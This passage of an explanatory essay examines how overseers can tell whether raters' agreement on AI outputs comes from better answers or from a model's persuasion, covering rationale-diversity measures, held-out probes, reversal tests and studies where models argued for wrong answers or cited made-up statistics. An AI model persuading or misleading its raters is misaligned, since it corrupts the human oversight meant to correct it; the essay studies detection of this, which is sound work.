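Several unrelated influences can also combine to produce a consensus. For about thirty years, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller attributes this to a prominent scientist's influential paper, a theory that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' interest in selling long-term treatments. An overseer who tests innocent causes one at a time could miss such a combination. If agreement rose by 12 percentage points, and guidelines explained 5, better outputs 4 and changes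 in the group 3, no single cause would explain the rise, but together they would explain all of it.

If raters fail Miller's conditions, their verdicts may still be right. Their agreement just doesn't provide an additional reason to think so.

### Why observation alone can't separate the causes

Even a large amount of data on raters' behaviour might not reveal why they agree. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), the economist Charles Manski considers why members of a group often behave alike. They may influence one another, or they may have similar characteristics and circumstances. He calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image without knowing anything about mirrors. The two move together, but no number of observations would show whether the person moves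 the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows the difficulty. Suppose each rater's chance of approving an answer has two parts: a base level, which depends on the answer and the rater's circumstances, and a fraction b of the group's approval rate, which represents influence from other raters. If the group settles at an approval rate of m, then

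m = base level + b × m.

An overseer observes that m is 0.9. Perhaps raters don't influence one another, so b is 0 and the base level is 0.9. But b could also be 0.5 with a base level of 0.45, or 0.8 with a base level of 0.18. All three possibilities fit the observation. Adding raters would make the estimate of m more precise, but it wouldn't help the overseer choose between the three.

In this scheme, persuasion by a model counts as a shared circumstance, because it reaches all the raters from outside the group. Even if the overseer knew that raters had no influence on one another, they would still have trouble telling better answers from more persuasive ones, because both can come from the same new model, reach raters on the same day and raise approval by the same amount. The timing of a rise in agreement helps identify its cause only if nothing else changed at that time, and developers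 often change guidelines and models together.

Comparing raters who chose to read the model's explanations with those who didn't would not solve the problem either. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate why with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him. But they may also have become friends because both like taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look exactly like influence. Joey's jump suggests that he likes risks, and their friendship suggests that Ian does too, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if neither affects the other.

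Raters in a hurry might similarly be more likely both to open an explanation and to approve an answer. Approval would then be higher among those who open explanations, even if the explanations persuaded nobody. The overseer could compare raters with similar experience and education, but an unrecorded difference might remain. Shalizi and Thomas raise this objection to a study that matched users of a messaging service on 46 recorded characteristics. They show that the problem disappears if researchers measure all the traits that affect people's behaviour, or all those that affect who forms ties with whom. Knowing that no trait has been missed takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

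An overseer can also mistake the spread of a behaviour for the effect of a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas found that when behaviour spreads between similar people, a trait they share can predict the behaviour without causing it. If a habit of approving confident answers spread within a team whose members all came from one country, an overseer might wrongly attribute it to national culture.

Observation can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose 60 percent of raters read a model's explanation and 90 percent of them approve the answer, while only 50 percent of the others approve it. The non-readers who approved make up 20 percent of all raters. We don't know how many of the readers would have approved without the explanation, so if nobody had read it, total approval could have been anywhere from 20 percent, if none of them approved, to 80 percent, if all of them did. By the same reasoning,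 if everyone had read the explanation, approval would have been between 54 and 94 percent. These ranges overlap, so the data are compatible with an explanation that had no effect.

Assumptions narrow the range further. If the explanation never puts anyone off, the upper limit without it falls from 80 to 74 percent. If readers would otherwise have judged just like non-readers, the answer is exactly 50 percent, but differences in haste or care would violate that assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by randomly choosing who sees the explanation, which most observers of social groups can't do. In his paper on the reflection problem, Manski concludes that evidence from behaviour alone is too weak to support strong conclusions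 about social influence, and that researchers also need controlled experiments and people's own statements about why they act as they do.

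## Do raters' reasons show where their agreement came from?

Raters' reasons can help show where their agreement came from, but only if an overseer knows what reasons people would have given without the model. If twenty people separately conclude that an answer deserves approval, they will probably notice different things about it. One may check the arithmetic while another recognises a quotation. If a model's argument persuaded all twenty, many may repeat it. The labels would be identical in both cases, but the reasons might differ between them. Varied reasons would also suggest that the group came closer to meeting Miller's condition of varied evidence.

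### Counting reasons

To measure this variety, a developer can ask raters to explain each label in a sentence and then sort the sentences into categories, such as "the calculation is correct" or "the sources are reliable". The comparison should cover only raters who gave the same item the same label, because people who approve an answer have different reasons from people who reject it.

Entropy is a standard measure of how widely the rationales spread across the categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of rationales in each category, and ln is the natural logarithm,

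entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same reason, and it rises as reasons become more numerous and more evenly spread. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of reasons, which is how many equally common reasons would produce the same entropy. Five equally common reasons have an entropy of 1.61 and an effective number of 5. If 80 percent of raters give one reason and 5 percent give each of four others, the entropy is 0.78 and the effective number is about 2.2.

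A simpler measure is the share of pairs of rationales in which both fall into the same category. In a large group, that share would be 20 percent for the five equally common reasons and 65 percent for the lopsided set.

The effective number tends to be higher in larger groups, because more people have had a chance to mention a rare reason. This matters when agreement is rising, because the number of approvers is often rising too. If 10 raters approved an answer last month and 18 approve it now, the overseer should repeatedly draw 10 of the 18 at random, calculate the effective number for each draw, and average the results. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) handled a similar problem by calculating how often an argument would have no match in a random sample of fixed size. For example, if a rationale matches two of the other nine in a group of ten, a random sample of five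 that includes it has a 28 percent chance of containing neither match.

### How much reasons vary without a model's influence

The most useful baseline comes from people who judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, as Kohli's AI judges did. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which annotators decided whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. One trained annotator sorted the 3,337 explanations into eight types of reasoning. A second independently sorted 100 from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI, so the types were fairly easy to recognise.

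Hong and colleagues then calculated kappa for labels when two annotators had used the same type of reasoning, and kappa for types of reasoning when the two had chosen the same label. Kappa for labels was higher in both datasets, so people who share a type of reasoning usually share the label, while people who share a label share the reasoning less often.

In one LiveNLI example, the first sentence described an author who began with hunches about what goes wrong in agency management, and the second described those hunches as unrealistic. Three annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. Two of them argued from general knowledge that such an author's hunches were probably realistic, while the third wrote only that the text did not describe them as unrealistic. A fourth annotator gave much the same reason as the third but chose "neutral".

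Even so, people often used the same type of reasoning without help from a model. The table shows how often pairs of explanations shared a type of reasoning, grouped by how four annotators' labels split.

| Labels from four annotators | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Two the same, two others different | 50% | 54% |

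Four explanations form six pairs, and if even one explanation differs in type, at most three pairs can match. An average of 76 percent matching pairs therefore means that all four annotators used the same type of reasoning on at least half of the VariErr items with unanimous labels. An overseer who saw four raters approve an answer for the same type of reason would have little cause for suspicion.

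Some of this uniformity may come from who the annotators were. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports that three of VariErr's four annotators were Chinese master's students in their twenties and the fourth a German postdoctoral researcher. Annotators also differ in how they reason. One LiveNLI annotator relied on general knowledge to draw an inference in 54 percent of explanations, compared with 16 to 26 percent for the other three. If a rater like this left a team, the mix of reasons would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

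A person can also keep a label but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people judged each of 225 statements against a photograph's caption and later against the photograph itself. The researchers examined 850 pairs of explanations for the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, both stayed the same in 234, and only the reason changed in 157. The rest were mostly rare exceptions or too vague to classify. So among pairs with the same label and clear reasons, the reason changed about 40 percent of the time.

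That rate is probably higher than normal, because the photograph supplied new evidence and the researchers looked only at statements where disagreement had shifted. The study also compares each annotator with themselves, so it doesn't measure how much reasons vary between people. But it shows that the reasons behind a label can change a great deal while the label stays the same. Two researchers who independently sorted 101 of the pairs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74.

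People who judge AI outputs can also reach similar verdicts for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), five people scored each of 50 conversations with AI models and ticked which good and bad behaviours they had noticed. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with an AI judge's, but the F1 score for agreement between their ticked behaviours and the judge's was 0.69 for good behaviour and only 0.11 for bad. The paper does not report how far the human raters' reasons differed from one another, so these figures can't serve as a baseline for agreement between people. Tick-boxes save the work of sorting reasons afterwards, but the list may suggest reasons that raters would not have thought of.

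### Why reasons can narrow innocently

Raters may give the same reason because it is decisive. In another item from Hong and colleagues' data, the first sentence gave a man's telephone number with area code 202, and the second gave it with area code 555. All four VariErr annotators chose "contradiction" because the numbers conflicted. Raters who check a program may likewise all reject it because it crashes. In such cases, careful, independent work would produce an effective number of 1.

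Sorting reasons into categories can also make them look more or less varied than they are. A LiveNLI annotator explained the same contradiction by writing that the man could be reached at a different number. This reason is almost the same, but it went into the category for word meanings instead of the one for logical conflict. If a developer merged those two categories between one month and the next, the effective number could fall with no change in what raters wrote.

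New guidelines can make raters' reasons more alike, as well as their labels. A rubric that rewards answers for citing sources gives raters both a verdict and a justification for it. Instructions for writing rationales can also affect how much the reasons vary. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which introduced LiveNLI, asked annotators to add new information, refer to specific parts of the sentences and avoid merely repeating them. Without such instructions, more annotators might have written brief, interchangeable explanations.

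Discussion can have the same effect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares how AI models and people deliberate in groups. Among the people, deliberation raised agreement about which considerations mattered by 0.077 on the study's scale, and agreement about what to do by 0.104. Raters who talk through difficult cases could therefore converge on both reasons and verdicts, even if no model took part.

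People can also adopt a model's reason because it is useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would answer a follow-up question and explained their predictions. After reading the model's explanation of an earlier answer, they often replaced simple rules, such as expecting the model to repeat itself, with a criterion stated in the explanation. Their predictions improved most when the follow-up question dealt directly with that criterion. When it didn't, a persuasive explanation sometimes led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Relying on the explanation made more sense here than it would for most raters, because the task was to predict the model. Still, when people repeat a model's reason, it may have either helped or misled them.

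People can also reach the same wrong interpretation of an AI's text without any deception. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which others. Individuals were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When a substantial majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

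### Why reasons can stay varied under persuasion

The effective number may barely fall even when one argument persuades many people. Suppose 10 of 20 raters approve an answer, two for each of five reasons, so the effective number is 5. A model then persuades eight more with an argument nobody else had thought of. Eight of the 18 approvers now give the same reason, but the effective number is still 4.9, because adding a sixth reason nearly offsets the effect of so many raters sharing it. If the model had used one of the original five reasons, the number would have fallen to 3.7.

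An overseer should therefore check which reasons have become more common, as well as how many there are. Total variation distance, which Riedler and colleagues used to compare labels, can measure how much the mix of reasons has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each reason's old and new shares, and it runs from 0, when the mix is the same, to 1, when none of the old reasons remain. In the example with the new argument, it is 0.44, which is large, although the effective number barely changes.

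A model could also avoid uniform reasons by giving different people different arguments. Kim and colleagues' study shows how much the variety of a model's arguments depends on its instructions. The study compared essays by models from five companies with 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times*. Without special instructions, the models kept making the same few points. Among the people's main arguments, 65.3 percent had no close match in the same debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but not pursuing sterility, while only two of the nine human writers argued this.

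These results support the concern, raised in the review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), that one dominant model or family of models could make human reasoning less diverse. They also suggest that getting advice from several companies' models might not give raters independent reasons. But the newspaper probably invited its writers partly because their views differed, so ordinary raters may offer less varied arguments than the writers did.

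When Kim and colleagues asked the models to vary their arguments, the share without a close match rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, well above the human figure. A model that varied its arguments this way could persuade a group of raters without reducing the number of reasons they gave, but it might still change which reasons they gave. Each model covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and 40 to 52 percent of its varied arguments matched nothing people had written for the same debate. If many exposed raters began to give reasons that unexposed raters never mentioned, that would suggest influence even if no single reason became common.

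People may also restate an argument in their own words. Sarma and Rajan, in *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, analysed about 1.8 million exchanges between people and 35 language models. They report that users' expressed opinions shifted but users hardly imitated the models' wording. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers inferred opinions from the text of ordinary conversations, and some apparent shifts may have been people moving on to a new question. If the finding is right, a search for copied phrases would miss much of a model's influence.

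Similar wording is also a poor sign of shared judgment among people who work unaided. In Hong and colleagues' data, explanations for items with unanimous labels shared 35 percent of their words in VariErr and 40 percent in LiveNLI, probably because the annotators were describing the same sentences. The overlap was only three or four percentage points lower on the items that divided people most. Wording is more useful for detecting pasted text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite a study that used text similarity to flag about 21 percent of focus-group participants as possible users of AI.

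### Reasons made up afterwards

People don't always know why they made a choice, so the reasons they give may have had nothing to do with it. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choices by differences that did not exist. Their reasons would not have revealed that position had led many of them to the same choice.

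If a model's confident tone swayed raters in the same way, they might each cite a different feature of the answer, such as its clarity or detail. Their reasons would look independent even though the tone had produced all their verdicts. Varied reasons are therefore weak evidence that nobody has influenced the raters.

Wu's experiment examined this problem by swapping AI responses and having participants justify each choice as the page presented it. The table shows where their justifications for the 200 swapped choices came from.

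| Source of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, because the comment was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response explaining that Lucifer's name came to be linked with Venus, the "morning star". After the swap, the page showed a response calling Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. That praise can't explain the original choice, because it was for the response the participant had rejected. Justifications given after an unnoticed swap did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing, so an overseer could not have used either to identify them.

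Over a third of the justifications drew on the original choice, so raters' reasons are not entirely made up. But about as many were too vague to trace to either response. Vague comments such as "good response" should be counted separately from specific reasons. If a developer grouped them into a single category, hurried raters would seem to share a reason when most had given none. Wu mainly used AI models to classify the justifications, with manual checks, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern.

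### Reasons written with AI

Some raters may judge an answer themselves but ask a chatbot to write the explanation. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites earlier research in which 34 percent of participants on a major platform admitted using AI to answer open-ended survey questions, and the AI-written answers were more alike than people's own. Similar explanations might therefore reflect how raters wrote them rather than how they judged the answers.

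The size of this effect depends on how many raters use a chatbot. Suppose raters' own reasons divide equally among five categories, but everyone who uses a chatbot gives a reason from the same one of those categories. The effective number of categories falls only from 5 to 4.9 if 10 percent of raters use a chatbot, but to 1.9 if 80 percent do.

Both of those shares are realistic. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI-written answers. They found them from fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, but from over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks. They could not confirm who had used AI, but the gap is too wide for a few misclassified answers to explain.

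The best evidence about how often people use AI for online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to records of 712,930 tasks those users had completed on Prolific. Although 68 percent of the users had used ChatGPT for at least one task, they had used it for only 1 percent of all the tasks. The study didn't cover other chatbots, so the true figure could be higher. People also used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and a task that involves rating difficult outputs and explaining each verdict may be both longer and better paid.

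5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the tasks done with ChatGPT's help. An overseer could therefore recalculate the spread of reasons without the few raters who seem to rely most on AI. A rule against AI is unlikely to be enough. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 cases in which a researcher decided whether to pay someone who had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban, and the person was paid in all 60.

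Reading the rationales does not reliably identify those raters. Xu and Malkin review research in which people did little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Their own study found that records of copying and pasting were more useful. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* notes that most detectors are meant for long texts, but patterns across all of one person's answers can reveal AI use. Blocking copy and paste is a less targeted remedy, and it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk.

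### Which comparison is informative

A low effective number of reasons means little on its own, because the normal level depends on the item, the raters and the method used to sort their rationales. Researchers can learn more by comparing how the spread of reasons changes over time among exposed raters, who have seen the model's arguments, and unexposed raters, who have not, when both groups judge the same items. Both groups need the same guidelines and the same instructions for writing rationales. Whoever sorts the rationales should not know which group wrote each one.

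Suppose the effective number of reasons among approvers falls from 4.5 to 2.5 in the exposed group and from 4.5 to 4.0 in the unexposed group. A cause that affected both groups, such as a new guideline, could explain a fall of 0.5 in each. If the groups were otherwise alike, the exposed group's remaining fall of 1.5 probably came from exposure to the model. The evidence for the model's influence would be stronger if the reasons that became more common were ones the model had given. None of the studies above made this full comparison, so we don't know how large a difference either manipulation or honest persuasion would produce.

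Even a clear difference would show only that raters got their reasons from the model, since both correct and false explanations can spread through a group. But rationales, unlike labels, also give the overseer specific claims to check. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one rater cited made-up economic statistics, and anyone who checked the passage would have found that they were not there.

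## What can test items kept away from the model show?

Held-out probes are test items on which a model has had no chance to influence the raters. They can show whether contact with the model has changed how raters judge other material, but only if the overseer has something to compare the results with. The most informative design randomly assigns raters to a group that sees the model's arguments or one that doesn't, so that the groups are otherwise similar, for example in their share of hasty raters. Both groups judge the held-out probes and the items the model argues about, once before the first group sees those arguments and once after.

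### How much of a rise comes from exposure

Suppose that on the items the model argues about, raters in both groups agree 60 percent of the time at first. Afterwards, agreement is 80 percent in the exposed group and 66 percent in the unexposed group. The effect of exposure is the difference between the two rises:

(80 − 60) − (66 − 60) = 14 percentage points.

The unexposed group's 6 points are an estimate of what would have happened without exposure. The other 14 points came from exposure, but either honest explanations or manipulation could have produced them.

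People's judgments can drift before a model influences them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. A slight bias in their first answers disappeared over 150 trials without AI input. In the next phase, they changed 33 percent of their answers when a biased AI disagreed with them and 0.3 percent when it agreed. Without the earlier trials, the researchers could have confused the drift with the AI's influence.

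Apart from the arguments, the two groups' work should be as similar as possible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 349 people had an AI assistant for some fraction problems and lost it for a final test. The 318 people in the comparison group had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen. The sidebar disappeared at the same point, so both groups had to adjust to losing part of the screen.

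It is less obvious what unexposed raters should see, because they can't judge an answer without reading it. If the answer is short, the developer can remove the explanation and show only the conclusion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made a similar comparison in one of four experiments with students. GPT-4.5 tried to talk the students out of the correct answers they felt surest about on reasoning questions. After a conversation, 42 percent adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a line stating it. The conversation therefore added 25 percentage points to the effect of a bare recommendation. It is harder to remove the explanation from an essay, because the text that raters judge is also the argument.

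Exposed raters may also repeat the model's arguments to colleagues in the unexposed group, so that group hears them as well. A developer can prevent this by assigning whole teams to one group or the other, but the comparison is then less precise because it involves only a small number of teams.

### What accuracy on held-out items adds

Suppose the overseer knows the correct answers to the held-out probes. Both groups start at 70 percent accuracy, and the unexposed group ends at 71 percent. The table shows three possible results for the exposed group.

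| Exposed group's final accuracy | Effect of exposure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | +7 points | Raters learned something that carries over to new items |
| 63% | −8 points | Raters took on a misleading rule |
| 70% | −1 point | Undecided |

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, gives an example of the first result. People who had trained with a predictive AI later scored 0.710 without it, while people who had never had its help scored 0.678.

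*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a case closer to the second result, an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some of the students worked with a simulated AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type of difficult case. When these students later worked alone, they repeated the AI's error and extended it to other cases. An honest mistake by an AI can teach people a bad rule as effectively as deception can.

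Neither a rise in raters' accuracy on held-out items nor a steady score proves that the model is honest. If the model invents a statistic to support one answer, raters may believe it without learning anything they would apply elsewhere. Their accuracy would then stay at 70 percent. A model could also teach raters a useful rule and still mislead them about particular items. To detect that, the overseer needs correct answers to some of the items the model argued about.

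A steady average can also hide opposite effects. If exposed raters improve from 70 to 74 percent on four-fifths of the test items but fall from 70 to 54 percent on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 70 percent. An overseer who suspects a particular mistake should therefore report accuracy separately on the items that test for it.

### When the result is undecided

The simplest reason for an undecided result is that the test was too small. Suppose each group has 20 raters, who each judge 20 probes before exposure and 20 afterwards. If we treat every judgment as independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the effect of exposure is about 9 points. An estimate of −1 would be compatible with any effect from −10 to +8, a range that includes both of the other results in the table. With 100 raters in each group, the margin is about 4 points.

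*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's scores in a game while they had it. In later rounds without it, they held an average of 0.25 more discs than people who had never had help, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. The help may have improved their unassisted play, left it unchanged, or made it slightly worse.

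Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for testing what people can do after an AI has helped them check claims. The protocol distinguishes an inconclusive result from evidence that two groups perform equally well. To show that exposure made no practical difference, an overseer would need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 3 points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

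In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models about a little-known scientific or technical development. Some then answered a question on a related point that the models had not debated. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that commercial supersonic aircraft existed would find this easier.

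People were 50.6 percent accurate on the questions they answered before the debate and 58.4 percent accurate on related questions afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the second figure, 49 to 67 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to the related questions, because people asked about the debated point itself ended with almost the same accuracy, 57.6 percent. But the gap between these two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data don't show that the groups were equally accurate.

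### The reversal test

In a reversal test, the model argues for one answer to a random half of the raters and for the opposite answer to the rest. If 90 percent of each half choose the answer they heard argued for, two raters from the same half agree with probability 0.82, while two from different halves agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In this case, raters agree because they heard the same argument, not because of the item itself.

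Now suppose that 90 percent of both halves choose the same answer. Agreement is 0.82 within each half and between them, so the side the model took made no difference. An overseer who saw only one half would see the same convergence in both cases.

The test is useful because it measures how far raters' verdicts depend on the model's arguments without requiring the overseer to know which answer is right. But it doesn't establish that the model has manipulated anyone in its ordinary work, because in the test the developer chooses which side the model argues. It can also be reasonable for raters to follow a one-sided argument, especially when both answers have some merit.

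Some models also refuse to take part. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked four models to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21 percent of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, and people's belief in the theories fell by 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Such a refusal is reassuring about how the model responds to that instruction, but it doesn't test how susceptible the raters are.

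A developer that runs a reversal test deliberately misleads some raters, so it should correct them afterwards and keep their labels out of the training data. Corrections worked in the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, where a second conversation rebutting the model's false claims left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start.

### What happened when models argued for an assigned side

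Several recent experiments came close to a reversal test. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude argued for randomly assigned answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued that a factual claim about COVID-19 was true or that it was false, depending on which side the researchers assigned. The 68 participants could question it over three rounds. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5.

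The table shows how often people ended up with the answer the model argued for. The figures from Liu and colleagues cover all questions, while the others cover only people whose first answer differed from the model's.

| Experiment | Model argued for the right answer | Model argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, quiz | 89% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 75% | 51% |
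| Jones and colleagues, first conversation | 84% | 57% |
| Jones and colleagues, last conversation | 76% | 82% |

In the first three rows, people's verdicts depended on both the argument and the item. People followed the model more often when it was right, but in Rahman and colleagues' study, about half of those who started with a correct answer still switched to the model's wrong one.

Most of this movement doesn't show up in average accuracy. Across all of Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a single model, accuracy fell only from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, because the model corrected nearly as many people as it misled. Carro and colleagues also found little change in the average, from 51.3 percent before a single model argued for an assigned answer to 48.8 percent afterward. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the model had little influence.

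Jones and colleagues' last conversation is the clearest case of verdicts following the argument alone. Students felt very confident about the questions in the first conversation but unsure about the one in the last. The small gap in favour of wrong answers in the bottom row could easily be chance, but there was no sign that being right helped the model. The experiment isn't a perfect reversal test, because the model always argued against the student's own answer in the last conversation, so the right and wrong arguments concerned different questions.

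Those students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Students in a second experiment did not, which is closer to the situation of most raters. The model persuaded 90 percent of the students it had advised correctly four times in a row, and 89 percent of those it had advised wrongly four times in a row. Without feedback, students apparently didn't learn which advisers to trust.

Costello and colleagues found that a model could also push beliefs almost equally far in either direction. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Nearly all the theories were false. When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate claims, arguing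 for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0. This favored the truth, but the model could still mislead people with true statements.

People don't always follow a model's argument. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either debated controversial topics with an opinionated chatbot or read a fixed statement, and their opinions barely changed. Many raters' tasks are probably more like the quiz than these debates, since people have less reason to defend a verdict about a program than a view about how to raise children.

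Hearing both sides can protect people too. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with a single model, compared with 9 percent of sessions in which two models argued opposite sides.

### Probes that are too easy or too unlike the work

A test item can't detect a model's influence if the answer is so obvious that nobody would change their mind. Schroeder and colleagues included two comprehension checks among each annotator's quotes. People failed 11.6 percent of these checks. The failure rate didn't differ significantly between those who saw the model's suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions strongly changed their other labels. The researchers had picked the checks from the labels on which unaided people agreed most, such as those where 13 or 14 of 15 gave the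 same answer. The checks could serve their purpose of catching people who hadn't understood the task, but they covered the cases where a suggestion was least likely to change an answer.

Jones and colleagues' results support this explanation. The model persuaded students less often when they were more confident in their original answer. The study's attention checks, which included counting the letter r in "strawberry", were even easier, with 96 to 98 percent of answers correct. If an overseer used questions like these as probes, accuracy on them could rise by at most 4 points, however much the raters learned.

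It is better to try the probes on unaided people first. Jones and colleagues tested their 30 main questions on 90 students, whose accuracy ranged from 19 percent on the hardest question to 88 percent on the easiest. An overseer could do the same and keep items that people get right perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the time, which leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall.

Probes can also miss damage to raters' judgment if they differ too much from the raters' work. A model that teaches raters to trust programs with detailed comments may badly damage their judgment of code without affecting their judgment of medical advice. Trattner distinguishes near transfer, which is to tasks that closely resemble the earlier ones, from far transfer, which is to tasks that don't. For a team that judges code, a near probe might be a new program with the same kind of bug, and a far probe might be a written explanation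 of a different bug.

In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, when the model argued for one conspiracy theory, participants' belief in others it had not discussed also rose. When it argued against one, their belief in the others fell. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is less certain than their main findings. But it suggests that a false argument can have effects beyond its own topic. An overseer who tested raters only on arithmetic, for example, would miss those effects.

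### Leaked answers and private help

Raters who already know the answer to a probe will get it right whether or not the model has influenced them. If 20 percent of the exposed group have seen the answers and the rest are still 70 percent accurate, the group will score 76 percent, and the overseer may think that exposure to the model taught them something. If the same share of both groups have seen the answers, the difference between their scores shrinks but does not disappear.

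Jones and colleagues used the same 30 questions in their first two experiments and gave participants the correct answers at the end, so students could have passed them on to later participants. There is little sign that they did, because average accuracy before any advice was 49 percent both times. An overseer can likewise check whether accuracy on a set of probes rises among new raters. A probe can also leak to the model. If its text enters the training data, it is no longer held out, and the model's later explanations may cover it. Using new probes in each round reduces both risks.

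A different problem arises if people whom the overseer counts as unexposed use the model privately. Suppose exposure lowers accuracy on held-out items from 71 percent to 63. If a quarter of the supposedly unexposed group use the same model and are misled just as much, that group's average falls to 69 percent, and the apparent harm shrinks from 8 points to 6. If raters in both groups ask the model about the held-out items themselves, the test no longer measures unaided judgment.

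A ban on outside sources helps only if people obey it. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches and AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them. Jones and colleagues also told students not to use outside sources, and asked them afterwards whether they had. In their third experiment, they excluded 17 of 486 people for admitting they had, and others may have used outside sources without admitting it. If people in one group have more reason to look for help, excluding those who do makes the two groups less alike than random assignment had made them.

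Supervised testing on a computer without access to outside tools would be more reliable. For raters who work from home, Trattner recommends recording how researchers checked for outside help and how much those checks could have missed. The rules should also specify whether ordinary web search is allowed, since judging with search and judging from memory are different skills.

### Effects that appear late

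A test immediately after exposure may catch an influence that soon fades, or miss one that takes weeks to develop. Trattner therefore proposes testing people after a delay. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they tried to tell real news items from fake ones. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent with help from an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer. But their unaided accuracy on new items just after these sessions was 15.3 percent lower in week 4 than at the start.

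The study had no comparison group without the AI, so boredom or harder news items could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the AI, did not change significantly. That makes a lasting loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a temporary effect of relying on the AI.

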